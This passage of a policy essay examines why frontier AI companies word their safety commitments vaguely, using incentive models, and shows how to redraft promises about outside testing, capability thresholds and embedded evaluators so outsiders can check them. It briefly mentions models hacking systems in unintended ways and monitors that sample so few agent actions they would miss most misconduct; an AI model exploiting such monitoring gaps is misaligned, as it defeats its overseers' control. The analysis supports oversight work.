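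Competition gives companies a reason to make promises conditional, but not to make them vague. "We will pause for sixty days if these four competitors do so by 1 March" would protect a company from pausing alone and still be clear. Karnofsky offers a partial explanation for the vagueness. Anthropic can't clearly see its competitors' safeguards or the models they use only internally, so an exact condition might force it into a damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

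Competition also doesn't easily explain why companies are vague about measures that take little effort, such as naming the officer responsible for risk. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone and remain competitive, though not that it could do so after making an open-ended promise to slow down.

A company that hedges only because its rivals are free to race should welcome a law that binds all of them. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but argue that Anthropic has done less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning requires. One person who replied to Karnofsky objected that Anthropic treats political support for a pause as outside its control, when its public statements help shape that support. Another defended the company, noting that it has backed regulation, funded political campaigning for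 it and opposed a moratorium on state AI laws.

### The trigger problem

If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop work, the company has a reason not to declare it. Suppose the company thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed. Declaring this would cost the company *C*. If it says nothing and the model has in fact crossed, the company can expect to lose *L* from accidents, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A company that considered only its own costs would make the declaration when

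*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 2, the company declares only when it is more than 50% sure that the model is dangerous. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the total loss to everyone were 20, society would want a declaration at any probability above 1/20, or 5%. Between 5% and 50%, the company would stay silent against the public interest, even without lying about any test result.

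One remedy is to require less of a company that declares a danger. If it only had to publish a report, at a cost of 0.1, its own cut-off would fall to 0.1/2, or 5%. The company would be more willing to admit the danger, but the admission would no longer stop anything. This trade-off is at the centre of the argument over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" under the old policy. Declaring that a system had crossed the next threshold would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which he thought would badly damage the company and bring little public benefit. He also felt pressure to conclude that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He expects the new Risk Reports to be more honest because they describe the risk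 without automatically triggering such damaging consequences.

The LessWrong user aysja drew the opposite conclusion, replying to Karnofsky that the pressure should cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Aysja argued that the company had responded by removing the consequence of crossing a threshold, while the conflict between commercial success and safety would keep growing. Aysja added that if the risk was too hard to measure, any company would find it harder to act safely, and that this difficulty was a poor reason to give up fixed limits.

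Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and that people are commonly reluctant to admit mistakes, which does not imply a failure of governance. He may have described his feelings accurately, but the incentive exists even if no executive mentions it. Risk Reports do not remove it completely, because a report that described an unacceptable risk could still alarm customers, investors and regulators, so the company would have some reason to soften it.

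The trigger problem could lead a company to loosen its wording, either by defining the threshold vaguely, so that it can plausibly deny having crossed it, or by weakening the promised response. Anthropic's revisions fit the second pattern. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and later made its threshold for automated research more precise, when crossing it had less severe consequences than before.

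Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in similar circumstances. So companies sometimes act before they are sure, though in both cases they could still release the model, and Anthropic described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable. The wording of OpenAI's framework is stronger counter-evidence, because its Critical threshold for self-improving AI is one of the most exact in any framework, even though the promised response is to halt development.

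### Divergent interests

A company may also hedge because it wants more freedom than outsiders would give it if they knew everything it knew. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows how such a difference in aims limits what any sender can credibly tell a receiver who needs the sender's information before acting.

Imagine a company reporting to a regulator on the safety of a model. Its safety, *s*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest). Only the company knows *s*. It sends a message, which costs nothing and which the regulator can't check, and the regulator then chooses how much freedom, *a*, to allow. The regulator wants *a* to equal *s*, while the company always wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from the result it wants:

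- regulator's loss: (*a* − *s*)²
- company's loss: (*a* − *s* − 0.1)²

The company can't credibly report the exact value of *s*. If the regulator believed exact reports, a company whose model had an *s* of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the freedom it wanted. The regulator would know this and stop believing the reports.

Two broad messages can be credible. Suppose the company says "dangerous" when *s* is below some dividing point *x* and "safe" when it is above. The regulator's best response to each message is the middle of the range it covers, which is *x*/2 for "dangerous" and (1 + *x*)/2 for "safe". A company exactly at *x* must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would do better to move the dividing point. The freedom it wants, *x* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

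*x* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*x*)/4, so *x* = 0.3.

The regulator responds to "dangerous" with 0.15 and to "safe" with 0.65. A company at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from each. Companies below 0.3 prefer 0.15 and companies above 0.3 prefer 0.65, so neither group gains by lying.

No set of three distinct messages is credible. The same indifference condition makes each range 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. Even if the lowest range had no width, the next two would be 0.4 and 0.8 wide, too wide to fit together between 0 and 1. For a bias of *b*, the dividing point for two messages is 0.5 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, so at that bias or above the regulator learns nothing from any message.

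Both the regulator and the company would do better with exact, truthful reports than with vague ones. The regulator's average loss is about 0.083 with no information, 0.031 with the two messages and zero with exact, truthful reports. The company's average loss is 0.01 higher in each case. The company would therefore benefit from an inspector who made its reports believable, if the inspection was cheap enough.

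Crawford and Sobel's model concerns reports about existing facts, so it fits promises only by analogy. A company controls whether it keeps a promise and may lose money or trust by breaking one, whereas messages in the model carry no direct penalty. The closest parallel is a company that knows better than outsiders how much it would sacrifice for safety and may want them to believe it would sacrifice somewhat more. Outsiders would have reason to discount an exact promise they couldn't check, and the company might be able to convey credibly only roughly how cautious it was.

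The regulator in the model also knows about the company's bias and allows for it, while real readers may not. The model leaves out the credit a company can gain when readers take a revisable policy as fixed. Habryka wrote in his reply to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy firmly bound the company. He quoted a discussion in which one employee, Evan Hubinger, had insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy said, not claiming that it would never change.

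If companies hedge because their interests diverge from the public's, their promises should be firmer where the two want the same thing. The firm wording on protecting model weights fits this explanation, since thieves would be taking the company's most valuable asset. So does the weak wording on halting development, since a halt would cost the company revenue and much of the benefit would go to other people. G42's promise of annual external audits counts somewhat against the explanation, since audits cost money and limit managers' freedom, though a smaller company may gain enough trust from audits to make them worthwhile.

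One commenter complained that few people were mentioning how much Anthropic's leaders, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain from the IPO. That financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence for Karnofsky's account, but it doesn't prove a motive, and his arguments could still be right. He concedes that nothing in the text of version 3.0 forces a company to produce a good Risk Report or roadmap, and says such policies depend mostly on having some people inside the company who take them seriously. Bowman's "LeCun Test" requires a policy to work without such people, which Karnofsky doesn't consider a good goal.

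### Testing the explanations against the wording

Each explanation fits some of the wording in published plans and has trouble with other parts of it.

| Pattern in the plans | Explanations it fits | Explanations it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't state the probability of disaster they would accept | Uncertainty, legal exposure, divergent interests | None clearly |
| Most frameworks lack a risk officer or internal audit | Legal exposure, divergent interests | Uncertainty, trigger problem |
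| Security promises are the most exact | Uncertainty, divergent interests | Legal exposure |
| Exits depend on what competitors do | Competition, divergent interests | None clearly |
| OpenAI has a dated target for an automated researcher | Competition, divergent interests | Uncertainty |

Uncertainty explains loose risk thresholds well. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe, so an exact limit might suggest more knowledge than the company has. Uncertainty is also consistent with the firmer wording on security. But it can't explain why a company leaves out internal audit, which banks have long had. It also doesn't always stop companies from setting dates. OpenAI set a date for building an automated researcher without knowing whether it could build one.

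Karnofsky gives a more specific reason for one loose governance clause, which set a high threshold for external review in version 3.0. A reviewer would see sensitive information and could criticise the company unfairly, and the company would struggle to respond without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the work. These are fair reasons to be cautious about outside reviewers, but internal audit and risk officers don't raise the same difficulties.

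He also says that the threshold for external review would ideally have been somewhat lower, and that it stayed where it was partly because the team lacked time to refine it. Some loose clauses may therefore have no strategic purpose, and lawyers or executives may not have weighed every "as appropriate".

For most governance clauses, the published evidence doesn't show whether legal exposure or divergent interests explain the hedging, because a company worried about lawsuits and a company that wanted to keep its freedom would both avoid firm duties. On risk tolerance, uncertainty is a third possible explanation. A company might not state how much risk it would accept because it can't estimate the risk, because a claimant could quote the number in court, or because the public would find the number unacceptable, and the omission alone doesn't show which reason applies.

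Competition is also hard to separate from divergent interests. A company that sincerely feared losing to reckless rivals would write an exit clause about them, but so would a company that wanted to continue anyway and needed a respectable reason. The trigger problem overlaps with divergent interests too, because it arises from the fact that a declaration hurts the company while other people bear much of the danger.

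Changes in companies' circumstances could provide better evidence of why they hedge than the wording alone. If a law bound every major developer to the same conditions for a pause, and companies then made firmer promises about pausing, competition would look like an important cause. If companies became more exact after lawmakers protected them from lawsuits over goals they had sincerely tried to meet, that would suggest legal exposure was a cause. If evaluators agreed on a reliable test for a dangerous capability and companies still wouldn't commit to a threshold based on it, uncertainty would be a much weaker excuse.

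## How to write a promise that outsiders can check

A company that fears lawsuits or careless rivals can limit what it promises without making the wording vague.

### Six drafting steps

These steps turn the questions on the code sheet into instructions for an author:

1. Name the act and the person or team who will do it.
2. Set a date, or a trigger that outsiders can see or that the company promises to announce.
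3. State the test before anyone knows the result, including who will choose the test questions.
4. Say what the company will publish and when, even if the result is bad.
5. Name the judge.
6. List the exits, who may use them and how soon they must announce it.

An author can check a draft promise by writing two imaginary news reports, one in which the company keeps the promise and one in which it breaks it. If the author can't write the second, the promise probably has no test. A colleague should then look for the easiest way for the company to comply.

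Outsiders who write a checklist can follow the same steps, with "the developer" as the actor. They should also estimate the developer's costs and say what evidence would justify withdrawing the recommendation.

### Rewriting a promise about outside testing

Suppose a company writes, "We will work with outside experts to test our most advanced models." Each row of the table adds one step, and reading down the middle column gives the new promise.

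| Step | New wording | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The head of model testing will hire two outside organisations to test each new flagship model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, | Counting a brief consultation as a test |
| Trigger | starting at least 30 days before customers can use the model. | A quick release when a rival launches first |
| Test | Each organisation will have 300 hours with the model, half of them with its safeguards off. | Cutting the tests short when the project is late |
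| Publication | Each will publish its findings by release day, and the company may remove only details that would help an attacker. | Control over when bad results appear |
| Judge | Each will also state whether it received the promised time and access. | Declaring its own promise kept |
| Exits | The board may cut the 30 days to ten if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and must announce this the same day. | Waiving the wait for commercial reasons |

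The wait is probably the most burdensome change. A company that releases a flagship model every four months would spend about one of those months on outside tests, though it could continue other work.

The new promise still has gaps. The company could call a model a "preview" instead of a flagship, so it should define "flagship", for example by a score on a named set of tests. It could also use the model internally for months before the tests begin. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research does external testing itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in happened before one of the models involved was publicly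 released. Starting the 30 days before internal use would close the second gap, but it would delay the company's own research.

### Rewriting a promise about a dangerous capability

"If a model shows dangerous capabilities, we will respond appropriately" needs more work, because neither the trigger nor the response is clear.

The author can start by stating the response: within 48 hours, the chief executive will suspend all use of the model except safety work. This promise commits the company to giving up revenue, a research tool and the option of a milder response, such as a new filter. If that is too much to give up, the company would do better to promise a smaller step, such as limiting the model to vetted customers, than to say that it "may" suspend use.

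A vague trigger such as "dangerous capabilities" could become "completes at least six of twenty simulated attacks on company networks, working alone with its safeguards off". The company can then no longer decide afterwards that the result wasn't worrying, but it has to accept some false alarms. If the attacks are equally hard and the results independent, a model that would complete 25% of such attacks in the long run has a 38% chance of completing six or more. A model that would complete 35% has a 25% chance of completing fewer than six. With 100 attacks and a threshold of 30, these chances fall to about 15% and 12%, but the test costs more.

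An outside organisation should write and score the attacks, because a company that wrote its own could make them too hard for the model. The company would then have to persuade someone else before discarding a question it considers faulty. The company should also publish every model's score, including those below the threshold. If it published only the alarming scores, outsiders couldn't tell whether a missing score meant a good result or a failure to report. The drawback of publishing every score is that rivals and criminals learn how capable each model is.

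The last step covers how the suspension ends and who can lift it early. The finished promise might read:

> An outside organisation named on our website will test each new model on twenty simulated network attacks that we have not seen. It will do this before staff use the model for anything except safety work, and every three months afterwards. If the model, working alone with its safeguards off, completes six or more attacks, the chief executive will suspend all use of it except safety work within 48 hours. We will publish every score within 14 days. The suspension will end when the organisation reports that the model, with its safeguards on, completes no more than one of twenty new attacks. The board may lift the suspension earlier only to defend against an attack already under way, and for no more than 14 days. It will announce any such decision within a day.

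### Three designs for an uncertain future

An author who doesn't know what the right threshold will be in two years can commit to an outcome, commit to a procedure, or state a goal and how confident they are of meeting it. A company can keep any of these promises literally without achieving its purpose.

| Design | Example | How to keep only the letter | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | By 1 July 2027, fewer than 1% of attempts to get past our filters will succeed | Count attempts by unskilled testers | Name the testers and their budget in advance |
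| Procedure | By 1 July 2027, an outside reviewer will publish a report on our filters, whatever it finds | Choose a friendly reviewer, ask a narrow question and ignore the answer | Fix the scope and access, and promise a dated reply to each finding |
| Goal with confidence | We are 70% confident of meeting the 1% standard by 1 July 2027 | Make little effort and call the failure expected | Report the staff and money spent, and score every forecast |

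A company that promises an outcome is free to choose its methods, but it needs a measure that will still be meaningful on the due date. Even an accurately reported 1% success rate can mislead, because if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Promising a procedure suits questions that nobody can answer yet. A company can promise a review without knowing what the reviewer will find, and outsiders can check whether the report appears on time. But promising a review doesn't commit the company to act on the findings, so it should also promise a minimum response, such as accepting each recommendation or explaining its refusal within 60 days.

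A company that states how confident it is can set an ambitious goal without pretending to be sure of meeting it, as Anthropic did for parts of its roadmap. One missed goal is weak evidence against a 70% forecast. But if a company gave 70% to ten unrelated goals and met four or fewer, its forecasts would look poor, because the chance of so few successes would be about 5% if the forecasts were accurate.

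The Brier score grades such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability, *q*, and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. A company therefore gets its best expected score by stating its real confidence. But it could also get a perfect score by setting ten trivial goals and being certain of them all, so the score rewards honesty and not ambition.

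### Third-party compliance reviews

Many promises concern conduct that a company can't show to the public, but it can let an outsider check whether it follows its own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An adequacy review instead assesses whether the framework and its use are good enough to control the risks.

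The reviewer can work directly from the framework or first translate it into a list of controls, specific measures that are either in place or not. For example, "We restrict access to model weights" might become "Two named managers approve each new user." The reviewer can then compare the approvals with the list of people who have access. A third method is to grade how well developed each process is.

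The access a reviewer needs depends on the promise. A reviewer can confirm from an organisation chart that a safety committee exists, but needs meeting minutes and internal reports to confirm that it met, and interviews to learn whether managers listened to it. For promises about monitoring or security, the reviewer may need to inspect the systems themselves. Homewood and colleagues' "minimalist" review uses only information about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company discloses only that a review took place. In their "comprehensive" version, the reviewer also examines procedures, daily practice and technical systems every 12 months. The public gets a summary, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

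Giving reviewers more access brings more risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging what reviewers read and giving each reviewer only the access their task requires. Employees may hide problems from reviewers for fear of retaliation or legal trouble, which is a reason to interview them in private.

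The company normally commissions and pays for the review, so the reviewer has a reason to please it. The conflict is worse if the reviewer also sells the company consulting or model tests. The reviewer's need to protect its reputation gives it a reason to stay impartial. Reviewers may also lack some of the expertise they need. Homewood and colleagues judged that the four largest accounting firms knew how to review compliance but knew little about frontier AI, while METR and Apollo Research had the opposite strengths. They suggest combining the two kinds of firm.

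Even an honest and expert compliance review doesn't show that the risks are low, because it only checks whether the company did what it promised. Suppose a company promises to test each model for biological risks before release, but uses a quiz too easy to detect the most dangerous kinds of help. The reviewer confirms that staff ran the quiz every time, so the company has complied. A framework that leaves out a whole category of danger can pass too.

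Passing a review is even less informative when the promises are vague. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model. They recommend specifying what would trigger this consultation. A company could write, "If two of our evaluators disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, we will consult an outside expert before deciding." A reviewer could then look for disagreements in the records and check whether the company consulted an expert. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers list every promise too vague to assess, which would show the company what to clarify in its next edition.

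### What the EU's Code requires

Developers can use the European Union's general-purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. The final text dates from July 2025, and its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Under that chapter, a signatory's framework has to describe:

- the points during a model's life at which the company will run extra, lighter evaluations;
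- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including measurable risk tiers;
- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier that its models have already reached;
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed;
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the framework.

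This list covers much of the first three drafting steps, but each company still writes its own tiers and criteria. According to Pistillo, the second draft also asked companies to define their tiers, "where possible", on a scale comparable across signatories, which would have let readers compare their frameworks.

Companies can forecast when a model will pass the next tier as a range or a probability distribution, which makes the forecast similar to a goal with stated confidence. Outsiders could compare the forecast with what happened, but much of the evidence goes to the EU's AI Office. The public is entitled to a summary of the framework only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

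At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they followed it. A compliance review would check only whether they followed it. However, the companies carry out this assessment themselves.

### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now", a promise that could give outsiders much better evidence.

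Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the commitment was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*.

Both pledges specify who will act and a recognisable action, but neither says when the access will start. The "now" in Anthropic's pledge refers only to when it made the commitment, and Altman gave no date. The main weakness is the term "employee-like", because a receptionist and a head of research have very different access. Neither pledge specifies who will judge whether it has been kept or the conditions under which it could be dropped.

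Anthropic announced 33 days later that METR's team had started work. The terms of the review settle some of what the pledge left open. The standard for METR's access is now the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, which is much easier to test than "employee-like". Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain excluded. METR may publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. These publication rights were not guaranteed, since Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

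Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists four conditions for evaluators. The first two are expertise and independence, which means, for example, that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The other two, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports, are sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, doesn't meet the last condition because it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. So far only METR has the access that the pledge describes.

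On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | "Ongoing", under the pledge | Four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
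| Limits on information | Three excluded categories | OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |

The terms at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reprints an NPR report.

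The other three agreements are also limited. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will publish what it finds, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

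OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The access is still substantial. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, which companies rarely show outsiders.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The published terms support him, since they require evaluators to get permission to talk to colleagues, which few employees need. But Altman set no deadline and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so a ledger should record the pledge as "partly kept" rather than "missed".

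OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by following the six steps. It might have written: "By 1 December 2026, one outside organisation will have the same access to systems, messages and staff as our own alignment team, for at least a year. We will withhold only customer data and legal advice. The organisation will publish its findings, and will say whether it had the access we promised." With that promise, OpenAI could not have chosen whom the evaluators talked to, and would have had to decide within weeks how to protect its trade secrets.

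### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to:

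- "robust internal controls" to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to ensure that models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team to ensure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee this work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes what they identify.

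The accord uses firm verbs, and its signatories write that their companies "are committed to doing this". It is also clearer than many frameworks about who will act. However, it sets no date for any of its four layers, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the layers includes publishing them.

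The clause on hacking could be read as a promise that models won't hack, which a single break-in would violate, or as a promise to have controls meant to prevent hacking, which a company could keep despite a break-in.

"Operating as intended" is a test of compliance with the company's own intentions. If a company intends its monitors to read one in every thousand of its agents' actions, and they do, the auditor can approve them even though they would miss most misconduct.

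Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since linked their evaluator programmes to the accord. OpenAI's programme matches the accord better than it matches Altman's pledge, because the accord requires an independent assessment but no employee-like access. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI is meeting the accord, but he points out that its announcement mentioned the accord and not the pledge, which he reads as a possible retreat to the weaker promise. The board committees are harder for outsiders to follow, since a company can create one without telling the public what it reviews.

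A signatory could make its part checkable without waiting for the others: "By 31 March 2027, we will publish our auditor's name, the controls it examined and its opinion on each. Within 60 days, our board committee will publish what the company will fix and by when." The company could then no longer deal with an embarrassing audit in private. Readers would also need the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were strong enough, not only on whether they worked as designed.
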